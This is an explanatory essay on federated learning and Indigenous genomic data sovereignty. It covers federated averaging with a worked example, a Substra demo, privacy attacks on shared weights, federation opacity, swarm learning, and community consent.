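In November 2022, Boscarino and three genetics researchers, Reed Cartwright, Keolu Fox and Krystal Tsosie, published *Federated learning and Indigenous genomic data sovereignty*, a three-page comment in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. Boscarino is the first author, which in the sciences usually means the person who did most of the work. According to the abstract, genomic datasets contain too few Indigenous people, which can make models for precision health (medicine tailored to a person's biology) less accurate and less useful. Sharing data openly would add to these datasets but undermine communities' right to govern decisions about their data. Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places without moving the data, and the abstract suggests that it "may facilitate secure and community-consented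 data sharing". Whether it does depends on how the training works and who runs it.

### Why communities object to open data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern how others collect, hold and use data about them. Mackey, Calac and colleagues ground it in free, prior and informed consent, a principle of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, in *Development of a Blockchain-Based Platform to Enable Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2026). The right belongs to a people as well as to each person in it. This makes practical sense for genomes because one person's DNA reveals a good deal about their relatives, and a finding about a small community affects members who never gave a sample.

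According to the scoping review *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples*, major funders in Europe, the US and Australia promote open access to the data they pay for. US policy also expects researchers to seek broad consent, which covers studies that nobody has designed yet. A second team can then use the genomes without asking the community or the individual again.

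Slides by Tsosie, which the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2023) put online, summarize a study in which Tribal community members worried most about this kind of reuse, where other studies use their data without consent. They were also concerned about whether the tribe had approved the research and whether the researchers understood Lakota culture.

The following spring, Boscarino co-signed Hugging Face's statement in favour of sharing models openly. The two positions have different defaults, but they are compatible because the statement allowed for exceptions, and Indigenous genomes are a good candidate for one. Gating, the Hub's nearest equivalent to asking permission, would only partly help, because the owner can't see what approved users do with the copies they download.

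### How federated averaging works

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and training adjusts them gradually until the output fits the data. In federated averaging, a common method, a central server sends the same starting model to every site. Each site trains it on its own records and sends back the new weights. The server averages them, counting each site in proportion to its dataset's size, and sends out the result for another round.

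Suppose two sites train a model that has a single weight. The first site has data on 900 people and gets a weight of 0.2. The second has data on 100 people, who differ from the others, and gets 1.0. The server averages the two weights in proportion to the number of people: (900 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.28. The second site has kept its records on site and raised the shared weight by 0.08, but the result is still 0.72 below the value that suits its own people.

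| How much the small site counts | Shared weight | Distance from large site's value | Distance from small site's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| By its size (10%) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| As much as the large site (50%) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One remedy is to give small or unusual sites more influence than their size alone would give them. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, discuss a version that gives more weight to whichever sites the model currently fits worst. They warn that it can "level down", making the model worse for everyone else. In the bottom row of the table, the model fits the small site much better but fits 900 people worse.

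Pooling the data wouldn't avoid this problem. If each site's value is the average of its records, putting all 1,000 records on one computer also gives 0.28. So with federated learning, a community may contribute data it would otherwise withhold, but the method alone doesn't correct for that community being outnumbered.

The example overstates the problem in one respect. A real model has thousands or billions of weights, so it can learn a separate pattern for each group if the two differ in ways that show up in the data. A community could also train the shared model a little further on its own records, if it has the computers and staff.

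In 2025, Montalvo, Requena and colleagues simulated a network for *Federated Learning for the pathogenicity annotation of genetic variants* by dividing public data according to which institution had submitted it. They trained models to tell harmful variants from benign ones, and the federated models generally did as well as models trained on pooled data, or better. But for one type of variant, a single institution held around 90% of the data. The researchers left that institution out of the joint training "to avoid bias" and trained a separate model on its data for comparison. This was sensible in an experiment, but a real network may not be able to exclude its largest member.

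### A demo with two hospitals

Boscarino returned to federated learning in April 2023, this time to explain it to beginners. Hugging Face's *Creating Privacy Preserving AI with Substra* (2023), which Boscarino wrote with three others, introduces an open-source program for the technique and a Space where visitors can try it. The Space belongs to Owkin, a company that uses AI to look for medical treatments. Boscarino also worked on the code. The file history of Owkin's *substra* lists three contributors and shows that Boscarino made the latest change.

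The demo, Owkin's *Federated Learning with Substra*, simulates two hospitals using tissue images from Camelyon17, a public benchmark for detecting cancer. Two sliders set the percentage of images containing cancer at each hospital, starting at 80 for Hospital A and 20 for Hospital B. A button launches the training in a new Space, and the visitor can compare the federated model with models trained at one hospital alone.

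It is a good lesson. At zero, a hospital has no images of cancer, so a model trained only there has no examples of what it is supposed to find, and it is easy to see why a second hospital would help. But visitors can't change the size of either hospital, so they can't reproduce the harder problem of the 900 and the 100. They also can't choose another model or another way of combining the weights, although Owkin promised further Spaces with those controls.

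The article reports that the federated model "almost always performs better" on validation data (examples held back from training) than one trained on data from a single source, but it gives no figures. A single overall score also wouldn't show whether both hospitals gained. That would require disaggregated evaluation, which Boscarino's earlier software was meant to support.

The article doesn't mention Indigenous data. Its main success story is MELLODDY, a project in which ten competing drug companies trained models on their collections of molecules without showing them to one another. Such companies have lawyers and can negotiate on fairly equal terms, but a tribe dealing with a research hospital often can't. The demo has since stopped working, and Owkin lists it with a "Runtime error".

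### What the weights give away

The article calls federated learning "naturally a privacy-first approach" because the data never leaves its source. The records stay there, but the weights leave, and they carry information about the records. In the two-site example, the large site's operators know their own value and the shared result. If the server also announces the sizes of both datasets, they can subtract their own contribution and work out that the small site's value is exactly 1.0.

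This gets much harder with many sites and many weights, but it remains possible. Hatherley and colleagues describe attacks that work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and others that reconstruct sensitive data. The first kind is easiest against sites with small training sets, which puts small communities at greater risk. One defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. It tends to reduce accuracy, and can do so more for some groups than others. The Substra article mentions adding further protections, such as secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a processor). But Hatherley and colleagues point out that several of the main defences need more computing power than many healthcare organisations have.

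### Nobody can inspect all the data

Keeping the data apart also makes the model harder to check. In *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2026) use "federation opacity" to mean that the people responsible for a model cannot access, analyze or clean up the data behind it. If one hospital labels its scans badly, or an attacker deliberately feeds in false data, the developers may notice that the model is making mistakes without being able to find out where they came from. They also can't look through the combined records to see whether some group is missing.

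For Indigenous data, some of this opacity is intentional, since the community wants to stop outsiders from browsing its records. But the community can't inspect anyone else's records either. The small site in the example receives 0.28 and can't check the data from the other 900 people. In a commentary on the 2026 article, Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong ask whose diseases and priorities a shared model mostly reflects, and who would be able to tell.

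A partial workaround is for each site to test the shared model on its own people and decide whether to publish the score. A community would then learn whether the model works for its members, which is probably what it most needs to know, without anyone having to open any records. But local testing would not reveal which site had caused a fault.

In *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) consider swarm learning, which has no central server. The sites elect a temporary leader each round to merge the weights, and a shared ledger records who took part and when. This removes one powerful intermediary and makes it easier to trace an update to its sender. Tracing an update doesn't show whether the data behind it was good, so Bak and colleagues want the sites to agree on data standards, audits and liability before training starts. They also argue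 that a small centre may deserve more credit than its volume of data suggests if it serves people whom other datasets miss. Nearly all of them belong to a swarm learning project, so their admission that the technology isn't enough is more convincing.

### Who gets to decide

Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026) argue in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* that federated learning reverses a colonial pattern, because it sends the model to the data and leaves the data where it came from. They draw on the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP), which distinguish holding data from having authority over it.

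The main weakness in the case for federated learning is that it leaves data with whoever already has it. This supports a community's sovereignty if the community runs the server. But if a university hospital runs it, the hospital can join a federation without asking anyone, and the community is no better off than before.

Hatherley and colleagues describe how a hospital could use federated learning, which Boscarino and colleagues proposed as a route to consent, to avoid seeking consent. In their example, James, an imaginary patient with a history of body dysmorphia, discovers that his hospital is using his records to train a system that rates the attractiveness of people who have had nose surgery. He tries to withdraw his consent to data sharing, but the administrator replies that no consent was necessary because with federated learning the hospital hasn't shared anything.

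Ownership of the finished model is a separate question. Kakraba and colleagues ask whether poorer countries whose data improves a rich country's model by 20% should get 20% of the revenue, the computing access or the intellectual property. There is no obvious formula for dividing these. In the two-site example, the small site supplies 10% of the people but accounts for the entire increase from 0.20 to 0.28.

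Fox, one of Boscarino's co-authors, has since worked on a system for making such decisions. Mackey and colleagues built the prototype with the Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led genomic repository on a reservation. Community members or their representatives vote on requests to use data, software enforces the result, and the community can later withdraw its permission. The sensitive records are stored in a database separate from the ledger that records the decisions. The system provides the consent procedure that federated learning lacks, but it is only a proof of concept, and voters need a cryptocurrency wallet to log in.

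Withdrawal also has a limited effect once training has begun. A community can refuse to join the next round, but each round builds on the weights from the one before. After 200 rounds, simply subtracting one site's contributions won't remove what the model learned from it.

The organizational work would also be hard for a small community. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* draws on three years of building a health data network across nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Even these established institutions in wealthy countries faced obstacles including the burden of coordination and disagreements over what counts as privacy or risk.

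Other scholars object to inclusion itself. *Rethinking the genomic diversity problem* (2025), in the Annual Review of Genomics and Human Genetics, is subtitled "Rejecting inclusion in defense of Indigenous sovereignty". The 2022 abstract treats under-representation as a problem to be reduced in an acceptable way. A community might reasonably not want it reduced, especially if researchers have misused its samples before and the resulting model would belong to someone else. Models may then go on working badly for Indigenous patients, including those who would have agreed to take part. This is a serious drawback, but a right to govern data means little if it doesn't include the right to refuse. Federated learning is best seen as an option for communities that already want to contribute, not as an argument for persuading others.

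### The PhD at UC San Diego

Boscarino went on to a PhD in Communication and Science Studies. UC San Diego's *Graduate Students* page lists their research interests as "Consent, AI, platform capitalism, community-owned technology, political economy, phenomenology, media studies". Platform capitalism is an economy in which companies own the online places where other people trade, publish or work, and phenomenology is the philosophical study of lived experience. Neither this page nor Boscarino's GitHub profile gives a start date or a thesis topic.

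Consent is the clearest link with the earlier work. It appears in the 2022 abstract and, as "consentful", among the Hub's categories of ethical projects. "Community-owned technology" would cover who runs the local server, though Boscarino may have something different in mind. As of December 2026, no papers or talks from the PhD seem to be online, which is not unusual for a doctoral student.

Other researchers who study consent and AI ask whether people can refuse at all. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* gives the example of someone who turns off location tracking on social media but can't do so in a ride-hailing app, so a company could still get their location from the app. Researchers also ask whether people understand the consent forms they sign, since many are long and full of jargon, and disagree about how much consent medical research needs.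 Hatherley and colleagues recall that Britain's National Health Service gave Google's DeepMind 1.6 million patient records to develop an app for kidney disease, and that the country's data regulator objected because patients would not have expected it. Yet they also cite evidence that many patients will accept less control in return for research that benefits the public, once they know the drawbacks of asking everyone. Some ethicists argue that patients have a duty to contribute their data, since they benefit from earlier patients' data. Dynamic consent, which lets participants review and renew their permission over time, is one attempt at a compromise, but participants have to keep up with studies they may have joined years ago.
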